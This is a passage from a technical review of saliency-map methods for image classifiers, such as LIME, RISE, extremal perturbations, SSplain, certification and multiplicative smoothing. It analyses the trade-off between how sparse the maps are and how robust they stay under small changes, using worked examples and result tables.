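Suppose one photograph fades gradually into another, and the classifier relies on region A in the first and region B in the second. A faithful binary map that marks exactly one region shows A at the start and B at the end, so it must switch abruptly somewhere in between. Any photograph can fade into any other, so a binary map that never switches abruptly must be the same for every photograph, such as a map that always marks only the central pixel.

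A graded map can avoid the jump by fading A out while it fades B in. Halfway through, it shows both regions at equal strength. With 50 regions of equal size, this lowers the Gini index only from 0.98 to 0.96. The jump therefore comes from requiring a fixed number of fully marked regions, and a map without that requirement can be almost as sparse.

Subhash and colleagues describe the conflict between robustness and faithfulness in similar terms. If a classifier changes quickly, a faithful explanation of it may have to change quickly too, and they call the resulting loss of robustness inevitable. But if an explanation changes faster than the classifier, both properties can improve together. For example, averaging the explanations of many nearby images can make the result more stable and more faithful.

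They also warn against simply limiting the local Lipschitz ratio, because the explanation would not reflect any small change to the image, even one that changes the prediction. They recommend making the explanation as robust as possible while keeping it faithful enough.

The same approach could work for sparseness. Subhash and colleagues describe effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that must stay visible to keep the expected error below a chosen tolerance. Applied to LIME, this measure would make the number of displayed superpixels depend on the classifier as well as the user. But the number can still jump from five to six after a tiny change in the scores, so the map would still have a hard cut-off.

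### Hard and soft thresholds

Suppose three regions have coefficients (0.50, 0.49, 0.10), and faint noise changes them to (0.49, 0.50, 0.10), a relative change of 0.02. If the map marks only the largest coefficient with a 1, it goes from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), a relative change of 1.41. The same effect occurs when superpixels swap places at LIME's selection cut-off.

Soft thresholding shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets those smaller than this amount to zero. With a threshold of 0.40, the coefficients become (0.10, 0.09, 0) before the noise and (0.09, 0.10, 0) after it, a relative change of 0.105. The table shows how the result depends on the threshold.

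| Treatment | Map before the noise | Gini index | Distance between maps | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | (0.50, 0.49, 0.10) | 0.24 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| Soft threshold at 0.20 | (0.30, 0.29, 0) | 0.34 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| Soft threshold at 0.40 | (0.10, 0.09, 0) | 0.35 | 0.014 | 0.105 |
| Soft threshold at 0.48 | (0.02, 0.01, 0) | 0.44 | 0.014 | 0.63 |
| Soft threshold at 0.495 | (0.005, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.007 | 1.41 |
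| Largest coefficient marked 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Soft thresholding cannot raise the local Lipschitz estimate, because it never increases the distance between two maps. Two coefficients that differ by 0.01 still differ by at most 0.01 afterwards. The drawback is that it also shrinks the map's norm, so the relative change grows gradually with the threshold.

The last two rows have the same relative change, so by this measure a map that singles out one of two nearly equal regions is fragile whichever kind of threshold produces it. Rescaling removes the soft threshold's remaining advantage, because dividing (0.005, 0, 0) by its maximum gives (1, 0, 0).

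Hard selection works well when there is a clear gap between the coefficients. If (0.50, 0.10, 0.10) becomes (0.49, 0.11, 0.10), the largest coefficient stays the largest, so the binary map does not change. The relative change is 0.03 without a threshold and 0.10 with a soft threshold at 0.40. Soft thresholding is safer near a tie, but it reduces robustness when the gap is clear.

The Lasso regression in the 2016 version of LIME acts much like soft thresholding, because the random vectors make the superpixels nearly uncorrelated. But the least-squares fit that follows restores the coefficients to full size, so a newly selected superpixel immediately appears at full strength, as it would with a hard threshold.

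### What a smooth classifier guarantees

A map can change abruptly because the classifier does. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, examine how much robustness follows from a smooth classifier. They draw two inputs x and x′ at random from the data and consider only pairs that are at most r apart. The score f is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant L if

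P( |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ ) ≥ 1 − α

Explainer astuteness is the corresponding probability for the maps A(x) and A(x′):

P( ‖A(x) − A(x′)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖ )

An astuteness of 1 means that practically all such pairs stay within the limit λ. Astuteness describes a whole dataset, while the local Lipschitz estimate describes the worst neighbour of one image.

For RISE, Khan and colleagues prove an astuteness of 1 at λ = √d · L, where d is the number of features, such as pixels. They assume that the score satisfies the Lipschitz limit for every pair (α = 0). The proof has three steps:

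1. The value of each pixel is an average of scores on masked images, so it changes by at most the largest change in those scores.
2. Hiding the same pixels in both images cannot increase the distance between them, so no score changes by more than L · ‖x − x′‖.
3. If all d pixels change by this amount, the distance between the maps is √d times as large.

The limit is 2√d · L for SHAP and for methods that hide one feature at a time, because each value is a difference between two scores and both can change. These results also hold for α above 0, but SHAP's guarantee may then be weaker than the classifier's unless masked inputs are rare in the data.

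Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, obtain the same factors for a classifier that is L-Lipschitz everywhere. They also allow other fills. L stays the same if the fill is fixed or drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the visible pixels. If the distribution does, L + 2BM replaces L, where B is the largest absolute score and M bounds how quickly the distribution changes with the visible pixels.

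This result does not apply to an inpainting network that returns a single picture. The formula treats any two different pictures as completely different distributions, however similar they look, so no finite M exists unless the network always paints the same content. If the painted content changes by at most k times the change in the visible pixels, a direct calculation gives a more useful limit, with L · √(1 + k²) in place of L. The guarantee therefore holds for a smooth inpainting network but not for one that suddenly restores a removed object.

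### What the guarantees imply for LIME and RISE

Lin and colleagues describe each method as a fixed set of weights applied to the scores of all 2^d masks. Setting every weight to zero gives perfect robustness but an empty map. To exclude such cases, they consider bounded methods, in which a region's value must lie between the smallest and the largest change in the score that revealing the region can cause. A region that never affects the score must therefore get the value 0. This rules out the uniform map, the map of the central pixel, and RISE, whose offset gives such regions a positive value.

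All bounded methods have the same factor of 2√d in this analysis. Lin and colleagues conclude that the robustness of an explanation in some sense comes down to the robustness of the classifier.

On fixed regions and with a wide kernel, LIME's coefficients have a stronger guarantee in absolute terms than RISE's values, even though the published factors make RISE look twice as robust as the bounded methods. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficients are Banzhaf values, a quantity from game theory, and another norm that Lin and colleagues calculate leads to the much tighter limit described earlier. If no masked image's score changes by more than δ, the list of coefficients moves by a distance of at most 2δ, however many regions there are. RISE's values can move by √d · δ, where d is the number of regions, which is 7.1δ for 50 regions. The difference comes from RISE's offset, because a rise of δ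 in every score raises every region's value by δ.

These guarantees can be too loose to be useful. If an attacker can lower a score from 0.90 to 0.10 by changing the image by a distance of 0.5, L is at least 1.6. For the faint noise in the earlier example, with a norm of 3.9, the limit would then allow each score to change by 6.2, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. The guarantee must cover the worst direction of change, even though random noise may barely affect the score. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are often far too conservative.

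### Experiments with smoother classifiers

Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. The explanations of the most strongly limited network reached an astuteness of 1 at a smaller λ than those of the other two. They also compared measured astuteness with the predicted minimum for three explanation methods on seven datasets with four classifiers. The measured value was higher on average in all 84 combinations. However, they set r to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs counted as close. The test therefore covers much larger differences than the imperceptible changes that usually matter for robustness.

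RISE was consistently less astute in these experiments than SHAP and CXPlain, which is based on removing single features. RISE's offset may explain this, since astuteness uses absolute distances and any shift in the average score moves all of RISE's values at once. The same offset can make RISE look robust when robustness is measured by relative change.

Khan and colleagues also compared LIME with SHAP on four tabular datasets and found that the ranking depended on the classifier. LIME was more astute on all four with a neural network, but SHAP was more astute on three of the four with logistic regression.

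Lin and colleagues made classifiers smoother with weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. They divided images into fixed square patches and filled the hidden ones with constant values. They added noise to inputs from MNIST and a dataset of wine measurements. With stronger weight decay, the explanations from LIME and RISE changed less, whether the change was measured by Euclidean distance or by rank correlation.

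The results for RISE on CIFAR-10 are weaker evidence, because most of the change in its maps was probably run-to-run variation. The distance between two RISE maps stayed between about 0.015 and 0.03 whether the noise had a norm of 0.1 or 2. For occlusion, which Lin and colleagues calculated exactly, the distance grew about twentyfold. On ImageNette, where the noise was much stronger, RISE's distances grew with the noise, and weight decay again reduced them. But strong weight decay also made the classifier less accurate.

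### Why these guarantees do not cover LIME's usual maps

LIME for tabular data can sort numbers into bins before it explains a prediction. Khan and colleagues point out that two inputs on either side of a bin's border can then get completely different explanations, no matter how close they are or how smooth the classifier is. Segmentation creates the same problem for images, because it can divide two nearly identical photographs differently.

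*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) avoids this problem by analysing C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of hiding regions. Averaged over the noise, C-LIME gives the same map as SmoothGrad. If the gradient's norm never exceeds h and the noise has standard deviation σ, the paper bounds the map's change by h/(2σ) times the change in the image. The noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily, so their average gradients are close even if the gradient itself changes abruptly.

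The printed limit is slightly too low and should be about 0.80 · h/σ. For the one-dimensional score |x|, the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and the averaged gradient changes at a rate of up to 0.80/σ, not 0.50/σ. More noise still makes the map steadier, but the map then reflects the classifier over a wider neighbourhood and may be less faithful at the image itself.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Lipschitzness and The Stable Rank for Comparing Explanation Models*, derive a limit for a version of LIME that fits a linear model to nearby data points. It also uses no superpixels:

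λ = L + C / (smallest distance between two different data points), with C = 2 · √(2|D| + L²r²)

Here |D| is the number of data points. The second term stays large even for a perfectly smooth classifier. If a dataset has 1,000 images, the closest two are 10 apart and the classifier always returns the same score, then L = 0 and LIME's map never changes, but λ is 8.9. Adding near-copies of the images, as a robustness test does, makes the smallest distance tiny and the limit very large.

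The proof also bounds only the difference between the surrogate model's predictions, not the difference between the coefficients shown in LIME's map. Two surrogates with coefficients (0.40, 0) and (0, 0.40) predict the same score for the unmasked image but highlight different regions. The proof also omits the penalty that limits the number of non-zero coefficients, so it does not cover the selection step.

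Simpson and colleagues rightly object that the astuteness score depends on the choice of λ, and they propose normalised astuteness, which does not require this choice. Since a network's exact Lipschitz constant is very hard to compute, they also suggest using the stable rank, an easily computed approximation of a matrix's rank, as a rough guide to how robust the explanations will be.

The table summarises what the guarantees cover.

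| Method | Assumption about the classifier | Largest change in the map per unit of change in the image | Changing superpixels | Hard cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Score is L-Lipschitz | √d · L | Not relevant, since RISE has none | No |
| LIME's coefficients with a wide kernel | Score is L-Lipschitz | 2L for the list of coefficients | No, fixed regions only | No |
| C-LIME | Gradient's norm is at most h | 0.80 · h/σ | Not relevant, since C-LIME has none | No |
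| LIME fitted to nearby data points | Score is L-Lipschitz | L + C / smallest distance, but the proof has a gap | Not relevant, since this version has none | No |

LIME's usual maps can therefore change abruptly even when the classifier is smooth. Guarantees for selected pixels or regions require other techniques, such as multiplicative smoothing or certification.

### Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

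Gradient-based methods provide evidence that a different classifier can have maps that are both sparser and more robust, but these methods need a different kind of smoothness. Lin and colleagues explain that perturbation-based maps are robust if the score changes slowly, while gradient maps are robust if the gradient changes slowly. The score |x| meets only the first condition, because its gradient jumps at zero.

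Adversarial training repeatedly makes small changes to training images, chosen to increase the classifier's error, and trains the classifier on the altered images. In 2020, Prasad Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index to show that this makes gradient-based maps sparser, according to a March 2026 study by Bhusal and colleagues.

Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing step inside the network during adversarial training. A Gaussian filter blurs the feature maps after the first block of layers, a learned layer recombines them, and the network adds the result to the original feature maps. This is meant to suppress small, rapid variations that make the gradient unstable. They also tried a median filter.

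They measured robustness in two ways. One was the structural similarity between an image's map and the map of a noisy copy with the same predicted class. The other was Relative Output Stability (ROS), which compares the change in the map with the change in the classifier's output, and for which lower values are better. The table shows the results for plain gradient maps.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with Gaussian filter | Adversarial training with median filter |
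|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| FMNIST, ROS | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 10.01 |
| CIFAR-10, Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, ROS | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| ImageNette, ROS | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.55 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets but worsened ROS. The Gaussian filter recovered only part of the loss in ROS but kept most of the gain in sparseness. With the median filter, both measures were better than with ordinary training on FMNIST and ImageNette, though not for every kind of map. For Integrated Gradients on FMNIST, the median filter raised the Gini index from 0.77 to 0.81 but worsened ROS from 7.26 to 11.94.

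Sparseness and robustness did not conflict when robustness was measured by structural similarity. Adversarial training made the maps more similar under noise, and smoothing increased the similarity further. Structural similarity is closer to the usual meaning of robustness because it compares the maps without dividing by the change in the classifier's output.

The formula for ROS may explain part of the disagreement. The general form that Subhash and colleagues give for this family of measures divides the change at each pixel by that pixel's original value. A change of 0.005 is 5 percent of a pixel value of 0.10 but 50 percent of a value of 0.01. Sparse maps have many such small values, so ROS tends to penalise them. The formula then divides by the change in the output, which adversarial training is meant to reduce. If the output changes half as much, ROS doubles even if the map changes as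 much as before. The worse scores after adversarial training therefore do not prove that users would see less stable maps.

The changes did not generally make the maps less faithful. In a test that removes the most important pixels first, adversarial training improved the score of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 from 0.42 to 0.49, with or without the Gaussian filter. On FMNIST, the score fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31 with adversarial training and to 0.28 with the filter.

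The loss in accuracy was much larger. With adversarial training and the Gaussian filter, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9 to 80.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 66.6 percent on ImageNette. Bhusal and colleagues compared maps only for images that all three main versions of the classifier classified correctly, so the map scores do not reflect this loss.

They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from FMNIST and CIFAR-10. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating for whether a map gave enough information was 2.08 with ordinary training, 2.99 with adversarial training and 3.33 with the added Gaussian filter. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. In a direct comparison, 58 percent chose the maps from the classifier with the filter as easiest to understand. But the participants placed the least trust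 in the most accurate classifier, so a clearer map can also mislead users about how reliable a classifier is.

Retraining helps only someone who can replace the classifier, because the new maps explain the new classifier, not the old one. Bhusal and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to LIME and SHAP. An earlier test by Bansal and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, because adversarial training made gradient maps much steadier but did not consistently improve the agreement between LIME's runs. That test varied only the random seed, so adversarial training may affect LIME's response to a changed image differently.

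## Methods that aim at maps both sparse and stable

GLIME and SLICE make LIME's results more consistent between runs, but both keep its superpixels, so a small change to the image can still change the regions. Of four other designs that go further, one averages over several segmentations, one searches for a single small, smooth mask, and one replaces the classifier with a smoother version. The fourth keeps only the pixels that stay important when noise is added to the image, and only this design guarantees that a small change to the image leaves the selected pixels the same.

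### Averaging over several segmentations

Making one map per segmentation and averaging the maps limits the effect of a change in any one segmentation. Suppose each of five binary maps marks a tenth of the image. Half of the marked area is common to all five maps, and the other half is different in each. If a slight change to the image moves the part unique to one map to a new place, that map has a relative change of 1.00, while the average of the five has a relative change of 0.26.

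Averaging makes the map less sparse. In this example, the Gini index falls from 0.90 for each map to 0.80 for the average. If non-negative maps have equal totals, the Gini index of their average is never higher than the mean of their individual indices.

According to *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024), XRAI and SWAG both compute several segmentations of the image and average a gradient-type map over each superpixel. They then return a weighted average of the results.

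RISE's random shifts of its grid have a similar effect, because the borders fall in different places from mask to mask.

### Superpixels with RISE's soft masks

Pihlgren and Främling combined superpixels with RISE's soft masks. RISE softens its masks by enlarging a coarse grid, which is impossible with irregular regions such as superpixels. They instead set the hidden superpixels to 0 and the visible ones to 1, then blurred the mask with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. In the classifier's input, the hidden regions therefore fade out towards their centres.

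The same blur turns the values of the regions into a map with a value for each pixel. If wⱼ is the value of superpixel j and Mⱼ(u) is how strongly hiding that superpixel affects pixel u, the pixel's value is

w(u) = Σⱼ wⱼ · Mⱼ(u) / Σⱼ Mⱼ(u)

The blurred superpixels add up to 1 at every pixel away from the image's edges, so the formula gives the same result there as blurring the ordinary superpixel map.

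Blurring makes the map more stable when a border moves. If a straight border between two superpixels shifts by one pixel and their values stay the same, the distance between the maps before and after the shift is about a sixth of what it would be without the blur. Blurring helps little when a superpixel splits, because the values of whole regions then change. Blurring also lowers the Gini index slightly, and RISE's offset remains unless the program removes it separately.

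Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, smoothing, mask sampling and formula, running the classifiers nearly a billion times. The table shows their faithfulness scores in percent, averaged over all the mask sampling methods. Higher is better.

| Regions and smoothing | LIME's formula, one value per region | LIME's formula, one value per pixel | RISE's formula, one value per region | RISE's formula, one value per pixel |
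|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 grid, RISE's enlargement | 14.9 | 16.5 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| 7 × 7 grid, Gaussian blur | 15.0 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| About 49 SLIC superpixels, Gaussian blur | 17.4 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 18.8 |

For both formulas, SLIC superpixels did better than the grid, and per-pixel values did better than per-region values. The two kinds of smoothing made almost no difference on the grid. Ties between pixels of the same region probably explain little of the gain from per-pixel values, because each step of the test removes five or six whole regions.

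How the masks were chosen mattered even more. With RISE's formula, 4,000 or 8,000 random masks gave the earlier score of 25.6 percent. Starting with masks that hide very few or very many regions lowered it to 17.8 percent. Hiding one region at a time gave 13.3 percent, and showing one at a time gave 14.9 percent.

Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the formula has little effect. Their conclusion holds with many random masks, where the four formulas tested scored between 24.0 and 25.8 percent. It does not hold with 400 masks that hide very few or very many regions, where the same formulas ranged from 9.0 to 17.3 percent.

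The experiment shows that superpixels and soft masks can be combined without losing faithfulness. It did not measure sparseness or robustness, so it does not show that the resulting maps are sparser or more stable than those of LIME or RISE.

### Superpixels from the classifier's activations

Segmentation algorithms such as SLIC follow edges in the image, whether or not the classifier responds to them. Boubekki and colleagues instead group pixels by the network's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute for each part of the image. Their method, Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS), has four steps:

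1. Enlarge the activations of several layers to a common size.
2. Scale each pixel's activations in each layer to length 1, and divide them by the layer's number of channels plus one.
3. Join the layers and sort the pixels into K groups with the K-means clustering algorithm.
4. Average an existing saliency map over each connected region of the result.

Early layers give regions that follow strong edges, while deeper layers give regions closer to whole objects or parts. In a photograph of a person beside a car, the deep layers of a classifier with no "human" class put the person and the wheels in the same region when K was 5. SLIC and the Felzenszwalb algorithm split the person into pieces.

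Any sparseness comes from the saliency map in the last step, since averaging over regions adds none. The regions may be more stable than quickshift's if the activations change little under faint noise. But K-means assigns each pixel to one group, so a pixel near the boundary between two groups can switch from one to the other. The result also depends on K-means' random starting point, and Boubekki and colleagues show two different segmentations of the same car photograph. They suggest hierarchical clustering as a deterministic alternative, though it takes much more computation.

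They also used the method to compare saliency maps of birds. Across many images, one group of pixels contained heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, and also a watermark. For correctly classified birds, RISE gave this group an average value of 0.535 and the other groups 0.458. XRAI gave 0.544 and 0.358. RISE therefore distinguished this group less clearly from the others, as its flat maps would suggest. However, the classifier does not necessarily rely on this group in every image.

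NAS needs access to the network's internal layers, so unlike LIME and RISE it cannot explain a classifier that only returns scores.

### Searching for one small, smooth mask

LIME and RISE combine the scores from thousands of random masks. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) instead searches for a single mask that lowers the score as much as possible while hiding little of the image. In its basic form, the method looks for the mask M, with values from 0 to 1, that minimises

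f(M · x + (1 − M) · b) + λ₁ · Σ (1 − M) + λ₂ · TV(M)

The first term is the classifier's score for the masked image, the second penalises the hidden area, and the third penalises roughness. TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring mask values. The saliency map is 1 − M, so it is high where the mask hides the image.

The area penalty makes the map sparse. Hiding a pixel completely adds λ₁ to the objective, so doing so reduces the objective only if it lowers the score by more than λ₁. This resembles soft thresholding, except that the benefit of hiding one pixel depends on which others are hidden.

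The roughness penalty favours connected patches. A hidden square of 10 × 10 pixels has a border of 40 pixel edges, so its total variation is 40, whereas a hundred separate hidden pixels have a total variation of 400. Without this penalty, the search could find a scattered pattern that fools the classifier without covering the object. The method also builds the mask at low resolution and enlarges it smoothly.

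The weight λ₁ is hard to choose because the same value can hide a large area in one image and a small one in another. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), by Fong, Mandela Patrick and Vedaldi, replaces the area penalty with a fixed target. The program sorts the mask values and compares them with a list in which a share a of the values is 1 and the rest are 0, where a is the share of the image that should stay visible. With four pixels and a = 0.25, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1), and a mask with the sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9) is at a squared distance of 0.06 from it.

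The method then searches for the smooth mask of this area that keeps the score highest. It can also minimise the score with the selected area hidden, or combine both objectives. If the mask is nearly binary, its Gini index is about 1 − a. The user therefore sets the sparseness by choosing a, much as a LIME user does by choosing how many superpixels to display.

### SSplain and its limit on non-zero pixels

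*SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) computes a soft mask for retinal images of premature infants. These images show blood vessels on a black background, and doctors look for wide and twisted vessels as signs of disease. SSplain minimises the classification error on the visible part of the image plus a roughness penalty. Mask values must lie between 0 and 1, black pixels must get 0, and at most a set number of pixels can have non-zero values.

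A limit on the number of non-zero pixels is stricter than a limit on their sum. If the sum may not exceed 10, the mask can have 10 pixels with the value 1 or 100 pixels with the value 0.1. But ordinary gradient descent cannot enforce a limit on the number. SSplain therefore uses an algorithm called ADMM (Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers), which keeps two extra copies of the mask and repeats three steps:

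1. Lower the classification error and the roughness by gradient descent, while pulling the mask towards both copies.
2. In one copy, keep the largest values up to the limit and set the others to 0. In the other, clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Add the remaining difference between the mask and each copy to a correction term for the next round.

The printed algorithm returns the mask, not the copy that strictly satisfies the limit, so the final map may satisfy the limit only approximately. The first step needs the classifier's gradients, although Sunger and colleagues call the classifier a black box.

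On 100 retinal images, SSplain did better than nine other methods on both deletion and insertion tests. On FMNIST, it did best on the insertion test, but occlusion and gradient-times-input did better on deletion. SSplain took about 30 seconds per retinal image, compared with 28 for LIME with 200 masks and 222 for extremal perturbations.

Much of the maps' sparseness comes from the image. If vessels cover a tenth of the image, a map that marks every vessel pixel equally already has a Gini index of 0.90. The standard setting lets a map mark at most half the vessel pixels, which raises the index to at least 0.95 for any classifier. Stricter limits made the maps less faithful.

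The starting mask is also a copy of the image's brightness, scaled to run from 0 to 1. When Sunger and colleagues instead started with the value 1 on every vessel pixel, the maps were less sparse, less smooth and worse on every measure, even after 400 rounds instead of 50. Part of the structure in a good-looking map may therefore come from the starting mask. The classifier also affects the map, since randomising the network's weights changed it in their example.

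### Smooth across the image, but not necessarily stable

Sunger and colleagues measured smoothness by the size of the largest connected piece of vessel among the top pixels. They did not test whether a slightly changed image gets a similar map.

A smooth map can still change abruptly between two similar images. Suppose an image has a score of 0.90 and contains two equally large regions, A and B. Hiding A lowers the score to 0.40, hiding B to 0.41, and hiding both to 0.38. With a penalty of 0.10 per hidden region, the totals are 0.50 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.58 for both. If partly hiding the regions offers no advantage, the best mask hides only A.

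If faint noise swaps the scores of 0.40 and 0.41, B becomes the best choice. The relative change is 1.41, even though each mask is a single patch with soft edges. The roughness penalty cannot prevent this because it compares neighbouring pixels in one map, not the maps of similar images. The search can also stop at different local solutions for two nearly identical images.

### Keeping only pixels that stay selected under noise

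The certification procedure of Anani and colleagues works with any saliency method. It records whether each pixel is in the top K percent for each of 100 noisy copies of the image. It certifies a pixel as important if its probability of being in the top K percent is above a threshold τ, and as unimportant if its probability of being outside is above τ. It abstains on all other pixels.

The default threshold is 0.75, but a pixel needs more than 75 matching results out of 100 to pass. The program has to rule out that a pixel with a true matching rate of 0.75 or less reached its count by luck, with an error rate of 0.1 percent. A single pixel tested alone needs at least 89 matching results. With a strict correction for testing all 50,176 pixels together, each pixel needs at least 96.

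The guarantee covers every change to the image with a Euclidean norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value below which a fraction τ of the standard normal distribution lies. For τ = 0.75, this value is 0.67, so σ = 0.15 gives the earlier radius of 0.10. The certificate applies to the combined result over all noisy copies, not to a single map of the original image.

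A larger radius requires stronger noise or a higher threshold. To cover every change with a norm of up to 3.9, the size of the faint noise in the earlier example, the procedure would need noise with a standard deviation of 5.8. Colour values range only from 0 to 1, so noise this strong would leave nothing of the image visible.

A threshold of 0.95 would raise the radius to 0.25, but it needs more than 100 noisy copies. A pixel with a 0.95 chance of getting a given result in each copy would get it in all 100 with a probability of 0.6 percent, which exceeds the permitted 0.1 percent. In the tests, no method had any certified pixels at this threshold.

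K sets the sparseness. With K at 10, each copy selects 10 percent of the pixels. A pixel must be selected in more than three quarters of the copies to be certified as important, so at most 13 percent of pixels can be. If the final map gives abstaining pixels the value 0, its Gini index is at least 0.87. But abstentions also make a map sparser, so a high index can mean that few pixels passed the test.

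Comparing several values of K shows finer differences. In one image of a fish, the certified map for layer-wise relevance propagation covered the eye at K = 5 and the whole fish at K = 50. Overlaying these maps gives a graded picture with every level certified.

A low K also makes the total share of certified pixels misleading. Suppose a program returns fresh random noise as its map each time. With K at 10, each pixel falls into the bottom group with probability 0.9, above the threshold of 0.75. With enough copies, the procedure would certify the entire image as unimportant and give the program a perfect score. With K at 30, it would certify nothing, because the probability drops to 0.7, below the threshold.

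Anani and colleagues used K = 30 to compare robustness with localisation on five classifiers. At the level of input pixels, RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation balanced the two best. Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients put more of their certified top pixels in the correct image on some networks, but almost none of their pixels were certified, which left most of the image undecided.

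Mapping many noisy copies of an image takes a lot of computation with perturbation-based methods. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 masks for each RISE map, so mapping 100 noisy copies of one image takes 600,000 runs of the classifier.

### Smoothing the classifier over random masks

A sparse explanation can also fail when the user adds context to it. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) give the example of a goldfish photograph in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. With only the top quarter of the image visible, a classifier gave "goldfish" a probability of 96 percent. Revealing one more patch of 28 × 28 pixels changed the top prediction to "axolotl", at 55 percent against 30 percent for "goldfish".

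Xue and colleagues call an explanation stable if revealing more of the image never changes the predicted class. This is hard to guarantee for every addition, so they use two weaker properties. An explanation is incrementally stable with radius r if revealing up to r more patches does not change the class. It is decrementally stable with radius r if hiding up to r unselected patches of the full image does not change the class.

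Their method, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the classifier with an average over random masks. Each patch stays visible with probability λ, and the smoothed score is the average score of the masked images. The radius follows in three steps:

1. Revealing one more patch makes a difference only in the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of all masks.
2. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the smoothed score of any class changes by at most λ.
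3. The top class can lose λ while the runner-up gains λ, so each patch closes the gap between them by at most 2λ.

If the top two classes have smoothed scores g₁ and g₂, the class therefore stays the same for up to

r = (g₁ − g₂) / (2λ)

patches. For incremental stability, the scores are those of the explanation alone, and for decremental stability those of the full image.

A small λ gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. The gap between two scores cannot exceed 1, so the radius is at most 1 for λ = 1/2 and 4 for λ = 1/8. Xue and colleagues divide images into 64 patches, so even a radius of 4 covers only about 6 percent of the image. In their tests, explanations often stayed stable when up to half the image changed, which is far more than the guarantee covers.

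If each of 64 patches were randomly kept or hidden independently of the others, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible masks, too many for an exact average. Xue and colleagues therefore link the choices. Each patch gets a fixed number between 0 and 1, and one random shift moves all these numbers together, wrapping from 1 back to 0. A patch stays visible if its shifted number is at most λ. This leaves only 64 different masks, so an exact score takes 64 runs of the original classifier. LIME with 1,000 masks needs 1,000 such scores, so it would take 64,000 runs.

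Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate, even though Xue and colleagues first retrained each network on masked images. Accuracy fell as λ decreased. They describe the overall loss of accuracy as small, but the drop for ResNet-50 was pronounced. A vision transformer was less affected by missing patches.

To keep explanations small, Xue and colleagues add patches in order of importance until the classifier predicts the right class from the selected patches alone and both radii are at least 1. The number of regions in the map therefore depends on the classifier, whereas LIME lets the user choose it. SHAP tended to need the fewest patches and plain gradients the most, but many of the differences were small.

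Smoothing limits how sparse an explanation can be, because no patch can change the smoothed score by more than λ. With λ = 1/8, raising the score from 0 to 0.90 requires at least eight patches, so an explanation that does this covers at least an eighth of the image and has a Gini index of at most 0.875.

The guarantee also does not cover changes to the image's pixels, so a photograph and its noisy copy can have different explanations that are both stable in this sense. Certifying the map against noise as well would multiply the number of model runs. RISE would need about 38 million runs per image, using 64 masks for each of 600,000 smoothed scores.

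### A protocol for comparing the methods

These methods are meant to be stable in different ways, and most of their studies did not measure sparseness and robustness together. A fair comparison with LIME and RISE would have to test all the methods on the same images, classifier and changes, with about the same number of classifier runs.

Every method should be tested with the same fill, and the test repeated with at least one other. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on satellite radar images of floods, cites earlier work in which changing the size of a grey patch shifted the highlighted area. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), the deletion score for one network ranged from 0.537 to 0.659 across twelve baselines, which are the equivalent of fills in gradient-based methods. The baseline's effect on the stability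 measures depended on the network, so a fill that works well for one classifier may not suit another.

Methods that use superpixels need two tests. One keeps the original image's superpixels for the altered copy, and the other segments the copy again. The difference between the two results shows how much of the change in the map comes from the segmentation.

To measure sparseness for RISE, a study should report the Gini index of the raw map and of the map after Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction, which removes the offset without relying on the lowest pixel. For LIME, it should compute the index from the absolute values of the coefficients, before any other rescaling. If it also reports a binary map, it should state how many regions the user chose to show.

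Robustness tests should use several random seeds for both the original image and the altered copy. Researchers can then subtract the squared run-to-run variation from the squared distance between the maps. If two LIME maps of the same image typically differ by a relative change of 0.14, and maps of the original and the copy differ by 0.20, the alteration accounts for √(0.20² − 0.14²), or about 0.14. The tests must use the same number of noisy copies for every method.

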